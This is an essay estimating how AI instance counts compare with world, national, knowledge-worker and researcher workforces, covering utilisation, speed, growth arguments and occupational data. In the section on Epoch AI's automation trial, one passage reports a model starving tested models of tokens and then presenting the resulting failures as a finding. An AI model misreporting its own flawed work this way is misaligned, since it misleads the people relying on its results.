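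Whether to count idle time depends on the job. A hospital pays an emergency nurse partly to be there when a patient arrives, so quiet hours are part of the work. The same is true of an AI instance standing by to answer emergency calls, so for this kind of work it makes sense to count every hour for both humans and AIs. In writing software or analysing data, waiting produces nothing, so a fair comparison leaves it out for both.

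Idle time also costs different amounts, because an employer pays for an employee's slow afternoon, whereas chips can do other work while an agent's session waits. Hochstein points out that the Anthropic study never discusses whether agent utilisation matters to the business. It may matter little, because if an employee's time is the scarcer resource, it could be sensible to leave ten agents waiting so that one always has a result ready.

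### Serial speed

Neither ratio takes account of *serial speed*, which is how fast one instance gets through a task compared with one person. It is a separate multiplier:

work in FTEs = instances × 4.38 × utilisation × serial speed

Serial speed, like the hours factor, is easy to apply twice by mistake. Epoch AI's figure of 80 million workers for OpenAI already includes speed, because a model that writes faster produces more tokens. The running example counts sessions, so it doesn't include speed.

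A reader of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that imagines very rapid AI progress, used the multiplier to estimate how many jobs the scenario's AI systems could displace. For September 2026, the reader took 50,000 reliable agents that think at 15 times human speed and assumed that they work five times as many hours as people:

50,000 agents × 15 × 5 = 3.75 million jobs

The same method gives about 94 million jobs for October 2027, when the scenario has 330,000 AI researchers thinking at 57 times human speed. The factor of 5 is a little high because it implies that a person works 1,752 hours a year, slightly below the American average. A 2,000-hour year would give about 3.3 million jobs for 2026. The speed adjustment matters far more, since without it the 50,000 agents would account for only 250,000 jobs.

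Speed is also the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expects the leading company to be able to run about a million copies by the end of 2027 at 50 times human thinking speed. He equates that speed with 500 words a second, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words a second. Epoch AI assumes that a person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 6.3 a second, which would make the same copies 79 times as fast as a person.

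An AI that thinks 15 times as fast as a person won't necessarily finish a task 15 times as soon, because it may use more tokens. On Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as a person on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, a model that produced tokens 15 times as fast as a person would work at between about half and 4.5 times human speed. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may use fewer tokens. But the reader's calculation treats thinking speed as working speed, which assumes that the AI uses no more tokens than a person for the same task.

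It also assumes that nothing else slows the agents down. An agent that works for 60 minutes and then waits 16 minutes for a person to reply has a utilisation of 79%. If it becomes 15 times as fast, it does the same work in 4 minutes but still waits 16, so its utilisation falls to 20%. It then completes a round every 20 minutes instead of every 76, which is only 3.8 times as fast. Anyone who changes the estimate of speed or utilisation should therefore reconsider the other. Something like this may explain the 80% waiting time at Anthropic. With 20% utilisation, the agents in the reader's calculation work 1,752 hours a year, the same as the person they are compared with. This removes the factor of 5 and reduces the estimate from 3.75 million jobs to 750,000.

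Finally, the calculation assumes that the agents can do all of a job as well as the person now doing it. The reader made this assumption explicitly for the 2027 figure, treating the scenario's AI systems as general workers although they are specialised researchers. If an agent can do only 80% of a job's tasks, the employer still needs somebody for the rest. The agents could then displace far fewer jobs than the amount of work they do would imply.

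By both Redwood Research's and Anthropic's estimates, speeding up AI researchers' labour speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's claims about its Mythos model, Redwood Research guesses that speeding up researchers' labour about fivefold would double overall AI progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take a productivity increase about ten times as large as the one it had observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research is very sceptical of this and thinks a fortyfold speed-up of labour would much more than double progress.

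METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. By then, research staff had up to 19 agent hours for each hour they worked themselves, so the gain in results was much smaller than the ratio of agent hours to human hours. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

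## Comparing AI instances with the whole workforce

Comparing AI instances with the whole workforce suits questions about the whole economy, since almost everything an economy produces requires someone's work. But writers use several groups for this comparison, and the world has more than twice as many people as jobs, so the same number of instances can give quite different ratios depending on the group.

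### Population, working age, labour force and jobs

The widest group is the total population. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection for July 2026 as 8.30 billion, while the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion. The two figures differ by roughly 100 million people, about the size of the running example.

Our World in Data's *Work and Employment* explains that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, usually defines the working-age population as everyone aged 15 or over, whereas some other sources stop at about 64. The labour force is the part of this population that has a job or is actively looking for one, so it excludes most students, pensioners and unpaid carers. The employed are the members of the labour force who have work.

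Anyone who does at least one hour of work for pay or profit in the week of the survey counts as employed. Our World in Data gives the example of a man in Bogotá who cleans windscreens at a traffic light for whatever coins drivers offer. He counts as one employed person, just as a surgeon does.

*Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (Lennon, 2026) reports that the ILO projects 186 million unemployed people in 2026, or 4.9% of the labour force. That implies a labour force of about 3.8 billion, of whom 3.6 billion have jobs. World Bank data in FRED's *Employment to Population Ratio for World* show that 58.1% of people aged 15 or over had jobs in 2024, which implies a working-age population of about 6.2 billion. About 10% of the world's population is 65 or older, according to FRED's *Population ages 65 and above for the World*. Counting only people aged 15 to 64 as working-age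 gives about 5.4 billion, which is close to Karnofsky's 5 billion.

To compare hours, we also need to know how long people work. Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, combined surveys covering 160 countries and 97% of the world's population and found that people with jobs work 43 hours a week on average. The average includes unpaid farm work but not unpaid cooking, cleaning and care at home. GDP, the usual measure of output, leaves out the same household work, so the figure suits arguments about growth.

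The workforce of 3.6 billion people works about 155 billion hours a week, at 43 hours each. The 100 million AI instances in the running example would work 16.8 billion hours a week if they never stopped.

| Group | People | Headcount ratio | Average weekly hours per person | Hours ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total population | 8.3 billion | 1.2% | 19 | 11% |
| Aged 15 or over | 6.2 billion | 1.6% | 25 | 11% |
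| Labour force | 3.8 billion | 2.6% | 41 | 11% |
| Employed | 3.6 billion | 2.8% | 43 | 11% |

The headcount ratio more than doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, but the hours ratio stays the same because adding people without jobs to the group adds no hours of work. The table excludes work by children under 15. A writer who compares hours correctly can use any of the four groups and get the same answer.

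Dividing the running example's 438 million FTEs by the 3.6 billion people with jobs gives 12%, which is much closer to the true hours ratio than the 5.3% obtained by dividing by the world's population. Dividing by population counts every baby and pensioner as a full-time employee.

The remaining difference between 12% and 11% comes from using the conventional 2,000-hour year. Someone who works 43 hours a week, 52 weeks a year, works about 2,240 hours, and at that rate the running example matches 391 million workers instead of 438 million. If each worker takes two weeks off, the figure is 407 million.

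Working hours also vary with a country's income. NBER's *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025), a summary of Gethin and Saez's research, reports that adults, including those without jobs, work an average of 20 hours a week in high-income countries and 26 in upper-middle-income countries. One AI instance running nonstop therefore works as many hours as 8.4 adults in high-income countries or 6.5 in upper-middle-income countries.

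### The argument about growth

The argument from Epoch AI that AI workers could speed up economic growth has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A limited supply of labour holds back output.
2. AI can substitute for human labour.
3. AI instances can multiply much faster than people.
4. The share of all labour that AI supplies therefore indicates how much it will speed up growth.

The premise about multiplication has the strongest support. The UN projects that the world's population will grow by 0.83% in 2026. People could also work longer, but Gethin and Saez found that working time among adults aged 20 to 59 has barely changed over long periods. In the United States, it averaged about 30 hours a week in 1900, including people without jobs, and is almost the same today. By contrast, OpenAI's spending on computing power rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later, although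 Epoch AI notes that this growth might slow. The number of instances can also grow faster than the hardware. In a separate report from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

If instances and people do interchangeable work, the connection between AI's share of labour and growth is simple arithmetic:

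growth of all labour = AI share × growth of AI labour + human share × growth of human labour

In the running example, AI supplies about 10% of all hours worked by people and instances together. If the number of instances doubled in a year, AI alone would increase the total supply of labour by about 10%. Human workers would add a little over 1% if their number grew by 1.5%, the rate that the ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025) forecast for 2025.

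Epoch AI called its 7 million digital workers "peanuts" because, at eight hours a day, seven days a week, they supply only 0.25% of the hours that people work. By the same formula, doubling their number would add about a quarter of a percentage point to the growth of all labour. Epoch AI concluded that, with the hardware and costs of the time, growth would not be explosive even if AI could fully substitute for people.

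The world's 3.6 billion employed people outnumber the digital workers about 510 to one, so the number of digital workers would have to double nine times to catch up. At one doubling a year, that would take nine years.

The 7 million covers only OpenAI, so it understates the world's supply of AI labour. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If OpenAI used at most 30%, and other owners ran models on a similar share of their chips, the world's hardware could have supported at least 23 million digital workers. Even so, 23 million is under 1% of the number of people with jobs. The uncertainty in the 7 million estimate matters more, because the top of its interval is 300 million digital workers, who would work 16.8 billion hours a week, the same number as in the running example.

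### Whether labour limits output

The premise that labour limits output is partly true. According to the ILO, world GDP grew by 33.5% between 2014 and 2024, while employment grew by 13.2% and output per worker by 17.9%. More than half of the growth therefore came from each worker producing more, through better equipment, skills and methods, rather than from more people working.

In a common model of growth, a 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.52%, because labour receives 52.4% of total income by the ILO's estimate. The running example's 11% increase in hours would then raise world output by about 5.5% if the stock of buildings and machines stayed the same. Output could rise by closer to 11% once investment caught up. A 5.5% gain is about two years of growth at the 2.8% rate that the ILO's report gives for 2025. It would be a one-off gain unless the number of instances kept growing.

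There is also plenty of unused human labour. The ILO estimated that 407 million people would want a job in 2025 but not have one, which is close to the 391 million workers whose hours the AI instances in the running example match. If a lack of willing workers were the only thing limiting output, employers would already have hired most of these people.

Supporters of the growth argument can reply that the unemployed often lack the right skills or live far from the jobs, whereas an instance of a capable model can do skilled work for an employer anywhere with an internet connection. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument to one in which shortages of particular kinds of labour limit output. AI's share of all labour is only a rough guide to how much it relieves those shortages.

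### Work that instances can't do

The argument is weakest on how far AI substitutes for labour. A report by the research organisation RAND models two extremes. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work better. In "Agent World", AI agents can do tasks on their own at least as well as people, and can copy themselves. Counting instances as additional workers makes sense in Agent World, but in Tool World a person still has to do the job, so extra instances may add no more than extra copies of a spreadsheet program.

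The current situation is somewhere between the two. In a 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work that they once gave to a colleague or contractor. This means AI is replacing human work on some tasks, but those tasks don't necessarily add up to whole jobs.

Much of the world's work also requires a body. The ILO's breakdown of employment by occupation in 2023 gives a rough idea of how much. The last column applies its percentages to today's 3.6 billion workers.

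| Occupations | Share of employment | Workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary jobs and skilled farming, forestry and fishing | 40.2% | 1.45 billion |
| Clerical, service, sales, craft and machine work | 39.7% | 1.43 billion |
| Managers, professionals and technicians | 20.1% | 0.72 billion |

These groups mix physical and other work. The middle row includes clerks, who mostly process information, and the bottom row includes surgeons. The ILO's estimates of exposure to generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) are more relevant because the ILO analyses the tasks within each occupation. It estimates that 76.2% of workers are in occupations with little or no exposure, 16.3% have medium exposure and 7.5% have high exposure. Among farm workers and people in elementary jobs, 99.2% have little or no exposure.

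Those estimates date from 2025, and AI agents have improved a lot since, so the exposed share of office work is probably higher now. Progress in software has much less effect on the share of people who harvest rice or lay bricks. The ILO also warns that high exposure doesn't mean a job will disappear.

Counting workers probably understates the exposed share of the economy. Managers, professionals and technicians tend to be paid more than farm labourers, so they account for a larger share of output than of employment. They are also concentrated in rich countries, where they hold 44.3% of jobs. In low-income countries, 65.5% of workers are in farming and elementary jobs.

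If AI could do a quarter of the world's work, whether a huge number of instances would make the economy enormous would depend on how much that work and the remaining work rely on each other. For example, a house requires both an architect's plans and a bricklayer's labour, so a second set of plans is useless if nobody can build the second house.

For example, suppose every hour of work AI can do has to go with three hours of work it can't. Out of every 100 workers, 25 do the first kind and 75 do the second. If instances take over all of the first kind, the 25 can join the 75, and output rises by a third because 100 people now do the work that 75 did. Further instances then add nothing, because everyone is already doing work that only people can do. More generally, if AI can do a share *a* of the work, output can rise to at most 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) times its starting level.

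| Share of work AI can do | Maximum output, compared with today | Instances needed to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.33 times | 310 million |
| 50% | 2 times | 920 million |
| 90% | 10 times | 8.3 billion |

The last column is based on instances running nonstop at human speed and people working 155 billion hours a week. On these assumptions, the 100 million instances of the running example wouldn't reach the limit even if AI could do only a quarter of the work. People would move to the remaining tasks as instances took over their old ones, and output could rise by the full 11% given by the ratio of hours. But if the instances worked ten times as fast as people, 31 million would reach the limit, and the other 69 million would add nothing. Li and Bye's 1.9 billion agents running an efficient model would be far past it even at human speed. The share of all labour is therefore a reasonable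 guide to growth only when there are few instances.

The example is too rigid in some ways, because better plans might let bricklayers build a house in fewer hours, which would raise the limit. It is also too optimistic, because it assumes that people can move freely between jobs. An accountant in her fifties may not be able to lay bricks or may not live where builders are needed. If nobody changed jobs, the number of houses would not rise.

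Medical research already has a bottleneck of this kind. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* points out that any drug approved through clinical trials by 2030 is already in development. AI may help researchers find new candidates before then, but under current rules its contributions are unlikely to lead to approved products in time. The report forecasts that the physical parts of research and development will advance proportionally less than the digital parts.

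### Robots and people directed by AI

One objection is that AI won't always be confined to servers. If AI systems could control robots well enough to farm, build and care for people, the share of work they could do would rise towards 100%, and the limit on output would rise with it. *AI in 2030* notes that abundant digital work would create strong incentives to get past physical bottlenecks, and more resources for doing so. For example, a company that could design ten times as many products would have good reason to pay for robots to make them.

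Robots are still scarce. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, roughly 9% more than a year earlier. About 2.7 billion people work in occupations that the ILO considers barely exposed to generative AI, or nearly 600 for every industrial robot. A robot isn't equivalent to one worker, though, since a welding robot may do the work of several welders but be unable to sweep the floor.

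At 9% a year, the number of industrial robots would take eight years to double. It could grow much faster if better AI made robots useful for more jobs, and past growth is a poor guide to demand for machines that can do things today's can't. Still, someone has to build every robot, whereas a developer with spare chips can start another instance of a model within seconds. Even if AI learned to control a robot as well as a person controls their own body, a large number of instances would not immediately mean a large physical workforce.

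AI could also direct people. An instance could watch a repair through a phone's camera and tell an inexperienced worker what to do next, so that someone who had lost an office job could do useful work as an electrician's assistant much sooner. The example above assumed that people would move into the jobs AI can't do, and this kind of guidance would make that easier.

AI could also make people better at physical work. If AI guidance raised their output per hour by 20%, the limit in the 25% case would rise from 1.33 to 1.6 times today's output. That is a large gain but far from explosive growth, because each person still has only one pair of hands and works an average of 43 hours a week. Machines would have to do the physical work themselves to remove the limit.

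### A worldwide count beside one country's workers

Comparisons with national workforces give far more striking ratios. Li and Bye write in the subtitle of their summary that the growth in AI hardware "could support more AI agents than the US has workers". The American labour force was 174.2 million in 2024, according to World Bank data cited in Trading Economics' *United States*.

By headcount, the statement isn't true of Li and Bye's estimate of 33–171 million agents for the most capable models, because even the top of that range is slightly below the American labour force. It is true of the 1.9 billion agents that could run on a more efficient model. It is also true for the most capable models if "workers" means full-time workers and the comparison is of hours. Those agents would work as many hours as 140–700 million full-time workers, and *Counting AGIs* gives 135 million full-time workers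 for 2024.

The scope of the comparison is a bigger problem. Li and Bye count the agents that chips shipped worldwide could run, while the workers are all in one country. The running example shows how much this matters:

| Labour force | People | 100 million instances as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World | 3.8 billion | 2.6% |
| China | 774 million | 13% |
| India | 608 million | 16% |
| United States | 174 million | 57% |
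| Germany | 44 million | 228% |

Li and Bye offer the American figures "for scale", and they are harmless as a way to picture a large number. But they mislead a reader who takes 57% as the amount by which AI could expand the American workforce, because that would require every instance in the world to work for the American economy.

*Counting AGIs* makes a similar comparison, also using the running example's figure of 100 million. It suggests that 100 million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce. "Doubling" overstates the increase, which would be 74% based on the post's figure of 135 million full-time workers. The comparison also works only if all of the AGIs serve the United States.

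The AGIs would add 2.8% to the world's employed workforce, but that percentage understates their effect because it weights each AGI the same as an average worker worldwide. The United States has less than 5% of the world's labour force and produces roughly a quarter of world output at market prices. If the AGIs were as productive as American workers, and had the equipment and customers to match, they could add about 14% to world output.

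National comparisons are still right for national questions, such as how AI will affect wages or tax revenue in the United States. They require a national count of instances. Chip location is a poor basis for that count, because a data centre in Texas can do accounting for a firm in Munich. For questions about American jobs, the relevant instances are those doing work that American employers would otherwise pay people to do, wherever the chips are. If 40 million of the 100 million instances were doing such work, they would equal 23% of the American labour force by headcount.

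## Comparing AI instances with knowledge workers

Knowledge workers, such as accountants, programmers and lawyers, work mainly with information. They seem a much closer match for AI instances than the whole workforce, most of which does at least some physical work. An accountant receives documents through a computer, works on them and sends the results to someone else, and an instance can do the same with the same software. Knowledge workers are therefore a more informative comparison than the whole workforce for questions about office jobs.

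Li and Bye conclude that AI agents could soon work more hours than all American knowledge workers combined. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has no category for knowledge workers, as KMWorld's *The knowledge (worker) economy* points out, and neither does the ILO's classification of occupations. Anyone who wants to count knowledge workers therefore has to decide who belongs in the group.

### What makes someone a knowledge worker

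The management writer Peter Drucker popularized the term "knowledge worker". According to Bill Bennett's *Meet the Knowledge Workers*, Drucker first used it in his 1959 book *Landmarks of Tomorrow*, but said he was the second person to use it, after the Princeton economist Fritz Machlup.

Drucker later defined knowledge workers as high-level employees who use theoretical and analytical knowledge from formal education to develop new products or services, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Knowledge Workers*. The business writer Thomas Davenport, quoted in KMWorld, defines them more loosely as people with a lot of expertise, education or experience whose jobs mainly involve creating, distributing or applying knowledge.

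Davenport counted 36 million Americans, or 28% of the labour force, in the official job categories that fit his definition. The Encyclopedia.com entry states that in 2006 knowledge workers in North America outnumbered all other workers four to one, which would make them 80% of the workforce. That can't be right under Drucker's definition, since fewer than four-fifths of workers are high-level employees who develop new products.

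Both definitions depend on expertise, but whether the work is done on a computer matters more for a comparison with AI. A surgeon is a knowledge worker under either definition, but an AI instance can't perform surgery. A data-entry clerk probably isn't one, although copying figures between systems is among the easiest office work to automate.

### Counting by occupation

One way to estimate the number of knowledge workers worldwide is to add up the managers, professionals and technicians in the ILO's classification. These groups make up 20.1% of employment, or about 720 million people. They are probably the closest match to what Drucker and Davenport meant by the term.

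There is a good case for adding clerks when comparing knowledge workers with AI. If we roughly assume that about one worker in twenty worldwide is a clerk, the total rises to 900 million. This total still includes surgeons, nurses and laboratory technicians, who need their hands. It also excludes people such as telephone sales staff, whom the ILO groups with shop assistants even though they may work entirely through a headset and a screen.

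### Jobs that people can do from home

A job that can be done entirely from home rarely requires touching anything at the workplace, so remote work is another way to separate knowledge workers from other workers. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated how many American jobs can be done this way. They used O\*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves. As *Supply and demand shocks in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) explains, they looked for requirements such as working outdoors every day or operating vehicles and equipment. They classified each occupation as possible or impossible to do from home, then counted the people in the possible ones.

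The result was 37% of American jobs. These jobs accounted for 46% of wages, so they paid about 45% more on average than the rest. Today's labour force is 174 million, including the unemployed, and 37% of those with jobs is a little over 60 million people. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, Dingel and Neiman regard 37% as an upper bound.

They also applied their classification to 85 other countries and found that a smaller share of jobs can be done from home in poorer countries. Even at the American share, only 1.3 billion of the world's 3.6 billion workers could work from home, so the true number should be well below that.

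Sorting whole occupations into two groups hides a lot of variation within each occupation. *Supply and demand shocks in the COVID-19 pandemic* instead measures the share of an occupation's activities that people can do at home. Four of its authors independently judged each activity, and they disagreed most about activities that people can do at home in some industries but not in others. In a March 2020 survey that the paper cites, Adams-Prassl and colleagues asked American and British workers about their own jobs. The share of tasks that workers said they could do from home ranged from about 20% to 70% across occupations.

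Whether a job can be done from home is also only an approximate measure of what an instance can do. A childminder works at home but not through a computer. A hospital doctor's job is not classed as one that can be done from home, but the doctor may spend hours a day writing notes that an instance could draft.

Counts of people who actually work remotely are even less suitable, because they depend on how remote work is defined. The research and consulting firm Gartner (2021) forecast that 51% of the world's knowledge workers would work remotely by the end of that year, including anyone who did so for at least one full day a week. That is more than 500 million people, assuming around 1.1 billion knowledge workers, roughly the number Gartner uses. The World Economic Forum's *How agentic AI can drive workforce transformation* (2025) cites a forecast of only 90 million remote jobs by 2030.

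### Where 1.25 billion and 100 million come from

Most published estimates of the number of knowledge workers come from consultancies and software companies. Futurum's *Frontline Workers* gives about 715 million worldwide, almost the same as the ILO's count of managers, professionals and technicians. Gartner (2019) forecast 1.14 billion by 2023, without explaining how it reached that figure.

Gartner's figures for remote work suggest that it defines knowledge workers broadly. It expected 51% of knowledge workers and 32% of all employees to work remotely in 2021. If all the remote workers were knowledge workers, then 63% of employees would be knowledge workers. The share would be lower if some of the remote workers did other kinds of work.

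Li and Bye took their figure of 100 million American knowledge workers from Deloitte's *TMT Predictions 2025*, a set of forecasts about the technology, media and telecoms industries. Deloitte gives "over 100 million" for the United States and "over 1.25 billion" for the world. Its only cited source for both figures is a 2021 blog post by Asana, which sells software for managing work. The post gives the world figure but none for the United States. A copy of the post from April 2024 has no US figure either, so it seems unlikely that Asana deleted one after Deloitte read it. The 100 million may have come from another source that Deloitte doesn't cite.

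The trail for 1.25 billion goes one step further, to a surprising place. In the full report behind the post, Asana's *Overcoming disruption in a distributed world* (2021), a footnote to the number cites a briefing on the pandemic by the ILO (2020). The ILO's 1.25 billion are the people who worked in the sectors that the pandemic hit hardest:

| Sector | Workers |
| --- | --- |
| Wholesale and retail trade, including vehicle repair | 482 million |
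| Manufacturing | 463 million |
| Real estate, business and administrative activities | 157 million |
| Accommodation and food services | 144 million |

These workers include shelf stockers, waiters and factory hands. The total leaves out education and finance, which together employed about 229 million people, many of them knowledge workers. Asana's sentence was about how the pandemic had affected every knowledge worker, so somebody may have mistaken the number of workers affected by the pandemic for the number of knowledge workers.

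It's also possible that Asana cited the wrong document. Forrester's *The Global Information Worker Population Swells To 1.25 Billion In 2018* has the same number. But Forrester, a market research firm, was counting "information workers", meaning anyone who uses a phone, tablet or PC for work for at least an hour a day, specifically including cashiers and Uber drivers. Whichever source Asana used, 1.25 billion is not a count of knowledge workers. It would also be 35% of the world's workers, almost as high as Dingel and Neiman's upper bound for the United States.

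The figure of 1 billion knowledge workers is no better supported. 01.me gives no source for it, but uses it to calculate that 6.8 million digital employees equal 0.7% of the world's knowledge workers. It also says that knowledge workers earn $50–70 trillion a year. That is roughly what all the world's workers earn together, since world output is about $120 trillion and labour receives about 52% of it. One billion is plausible under a broad definition of knowledge work, but 01.me doesn't seem to have derived it from data on jobs or pay.

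The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey counts roughly 70 million people in management, professional and related jobs, and roughly another 30 million in sales and office jobs. The number of US knowledge workers therefore reaches 100 million only if every cashier and shop assistant is included.

| Way of counting | American knowledge workers |
| --- | --- |
| Davenport's 28%, applied to today's labour force | about 49 million |
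| Dingel and Neiman's 37% | a little over 60 million |
| Management, professional and related jobs | about 70 million |
| The same plus all sales and office jobs | about 100 million |

Li and Bye's conclusion still holds if there are 100 million knowledge workers, since even the low end of their range is 140 million full-time employees. If only a fifth of the hardware serves paying customers, the agents would do as much work as 28–140 million employees, and whether they do more work than American knowledge workers would depend partly on who counts as one.

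### The running example under narrow and broad definitions

With 100 million instances running nonstop, or 438 million FTEs, the worldwide ratios are:

| Comparison class | People | Headcount ratio | Hours ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Managers, professionals and technicians | 720 million | 14% | 61% |
| The same plus clerks | about 900 million | 11% | 49% |
| Gartner's forecast for 2023 | 1.14 billion | 9% | 38% |
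| Asana's and Deloitte's figure | 1.25 billion | 8% | 35% |

The hours ratio is based on an assumed 2,000-hour working year for knowledge workers, which seems about right for rich countries. Asana surveyed more than 13,000 knowledge workers in Australia and New Zealand, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US, and those in Singapore had the longest week, at just over 42 hours.

Compared with the whole workforce, the same instances have a headcount ratio of 2.8% and an hours ratio of about 11%. Comparing them only with knowledge workers makes these ratios three to five times as large, depending on whether knowledge workers are defined broadly or narrowly. The choice of definition changes the result by a factor of only 1.7, far less than the uncertainty in the number of instances. It's reasonable to use the narrow count of 720 million, which at least comes from a known list of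 occupations, and to mention that a broader group would lower the ratios.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

An hours ratio of 61% would mean much less if the instances couldn't do what knowledge workers do. Exam-style benchmarks are poor evidence on this, because their designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch AI has instead tried giving models its own employees' work.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* compares AI agents with one knowledge worker, the researcher Anson Ho, who picked tasks he did regularly and had the agents attempt them. The agents failed every task, though Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

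*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) expanded the trial to five categories of work and six leading models. The tasks included designing graphics and planning research projects, and the models had to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch AI graded the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

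The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after being given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, while a human designer made a clean one.

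A score of 65% doesn't make an instance worth 65% of an employee. The requirements it meets may be the easy ones, as Hong and colleagues point out, and someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. Suppose a task takes an employee eight hours. If checking and repairing an instance's attempt takes three hours, the employer saves five hours of the employee's time, but if it takes nine, the employer loses an hour.

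The standard may be a little harsh, however. Hong and colleagues write that a manager would have rejected or revised every October output, but managers also send back plenty of people's first drafts. Whether an instance can do the job depends partly on how well it responds to comments, and a single graded attempt doesn't measure that. Epoch AI's research also requires a lot of judgement, so instances might do better in an office that mostly processes invoices.

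Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. AI fails every remaining task partly because Epoch AI drops the tasks that AI can do, which makes AI look further from doing the whole job than it is.

### Tasks and whole jobs

An AI instance can match an employee at a task, such as making a basic chart, without being able to replace that employee. Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers are equivalent to people only at tasks, so dividing that figure by a count of employees gives little idea of how many jobs AI could take over.

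Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* explains that economists usually study automation by splitting jobs into tasks. It splits AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Such a list makes it possible to compare AI instances with the hours people spend on the tasks AI can do.

Asana's survey gives a rough idea of what this would mean for office work. Knowledge workers reported spending 26% of their time on the skilled work they were hired to do, 14% on strategy and 60% on "work about work", such as finding information and chasing colleagues for updates. Asana sells software that is supposed to reduce "work about work", so it has an interest in reporting a high figure for it.

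Suppose AI instances could do all of the skilled work and nothing else. The skilled work of 720 million knowledge workers is equivalent to 187 million full-time jobs. About 43 million instances running nonstop could do this work, so the 100 million in the running example would have more than twice the capacity needed. But none of the 720 million jobs would be fully automated, since every worker would still have meetings to attend and decisions to make.

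Employers could reorganise. If AI takes over a quarter of the work of four people, three people can do the rest, and one job disappears even though AI can't do any of the four jobs in full. Some of the work about work might also disappear, because a smaller team has fewer people to keep informed. In CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home*, Dingel and Neiman warn of a related problem with remote work. Jobs people can do at home often depend on jobs they can't, so the share of remote jobs is a poor guide to how much an economy would produce if everybody stayed at home.

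Reliability also matters more for a job than for a single task. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asks why AI had automated so little work when METR found that the best system could do roughly hour-long tasks half the time. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people still spend much of their day on them. This may be partly because people underuse AI, but a 50% success rate is also very low for an employee. Someone who does eight one-hour tasks a day, with an independent 50% chance of success at each, would get through a day without a failure about once in 256 days. Models can now do much longer tasks, but the same reasoning applies at any task length where they succeed only half the time.

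### Work that no employee could do

Treating an instance as a candidate for an existing job, as this comparison has so far, can also understate what it contributes. 01.me estimates that a digital employee produces 10 to 100 times as much code or written analysis as a person working without AI, if the software it uses is designed for programs to control. On that basis, the blog's 6.8 million digital employees could match the output of 68 million to 680 million people at such work. The blog gives no measurements to support the multiplier. For ordinary desktop software, where an instance has to click through menus, it cites measurements showing that the best agent in early 2026 succeeded about as often as people did but needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

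Instances can also do work that employers could never have organised with people. Suppose a company learns of a legal problem in the evening and wants to check 50,000 contracts by morning. At an hour each, that would take one lawyer 25 years. The company could start 5,000 instances with the same instructions and have the answers in ten hours, but it couldn't hire and brief 5,000 lawyers overnight at any price.

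The number of knowledge workers therefore doesn't limit how many instances could be useful. 01.me compares this with electricity, which created demand for new products such as refrigerators instead of ending up in oversupply. But the instances in the contract example do work that nobody was being paid to do, so they take no work from the 720 million. Counting them as 25 employees would also overstate their value if the company would never have paid 25 people to read the contracts.

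## Comparing AI instances with scientists and engineers

Most knowledge workers keep existing organisations running. A much smaller group develops new technology, and they are the natural comparison for estimating how fast technology, including AI, will advance.

The results of research also spread further than those of most other work. An hour of an accountant's work usually serves one client, whereas anyone can use a better algorithm once someone finds it. So even if there were too few AI instances to add noticeably to the world's labour, they could still change the economy by doing research.

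### Who counts as a researcher

Most countries count researchers by the rules of the Frascati Manual, the OECD's guide to research statistics. It defines research and development (R&D) as creative, systematic work to increase knowledge or find new applications for it. According to Our World in Data's *Number of R&D researchers per million people*, R&D covers basic research, applied research and "experimental development", which is systematic work on new or substantially improved products and processes. An engineer who designs a new gearbox is doing R&D, but one who checks finished gearboxes for faults usually isn't. Historians can also count as researchers, because the definition includes the humanities.

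Researchers are the professionals who create new knowledge or products, and those who manage their projects. Master's and doctoral students count if they do R&D. R&D personnel is a wider category that also includes technicians and support staff. According to the OECD (2026), researchers make up 68% of R&D personnel on average in OECD and EU countries, but 42% in China.

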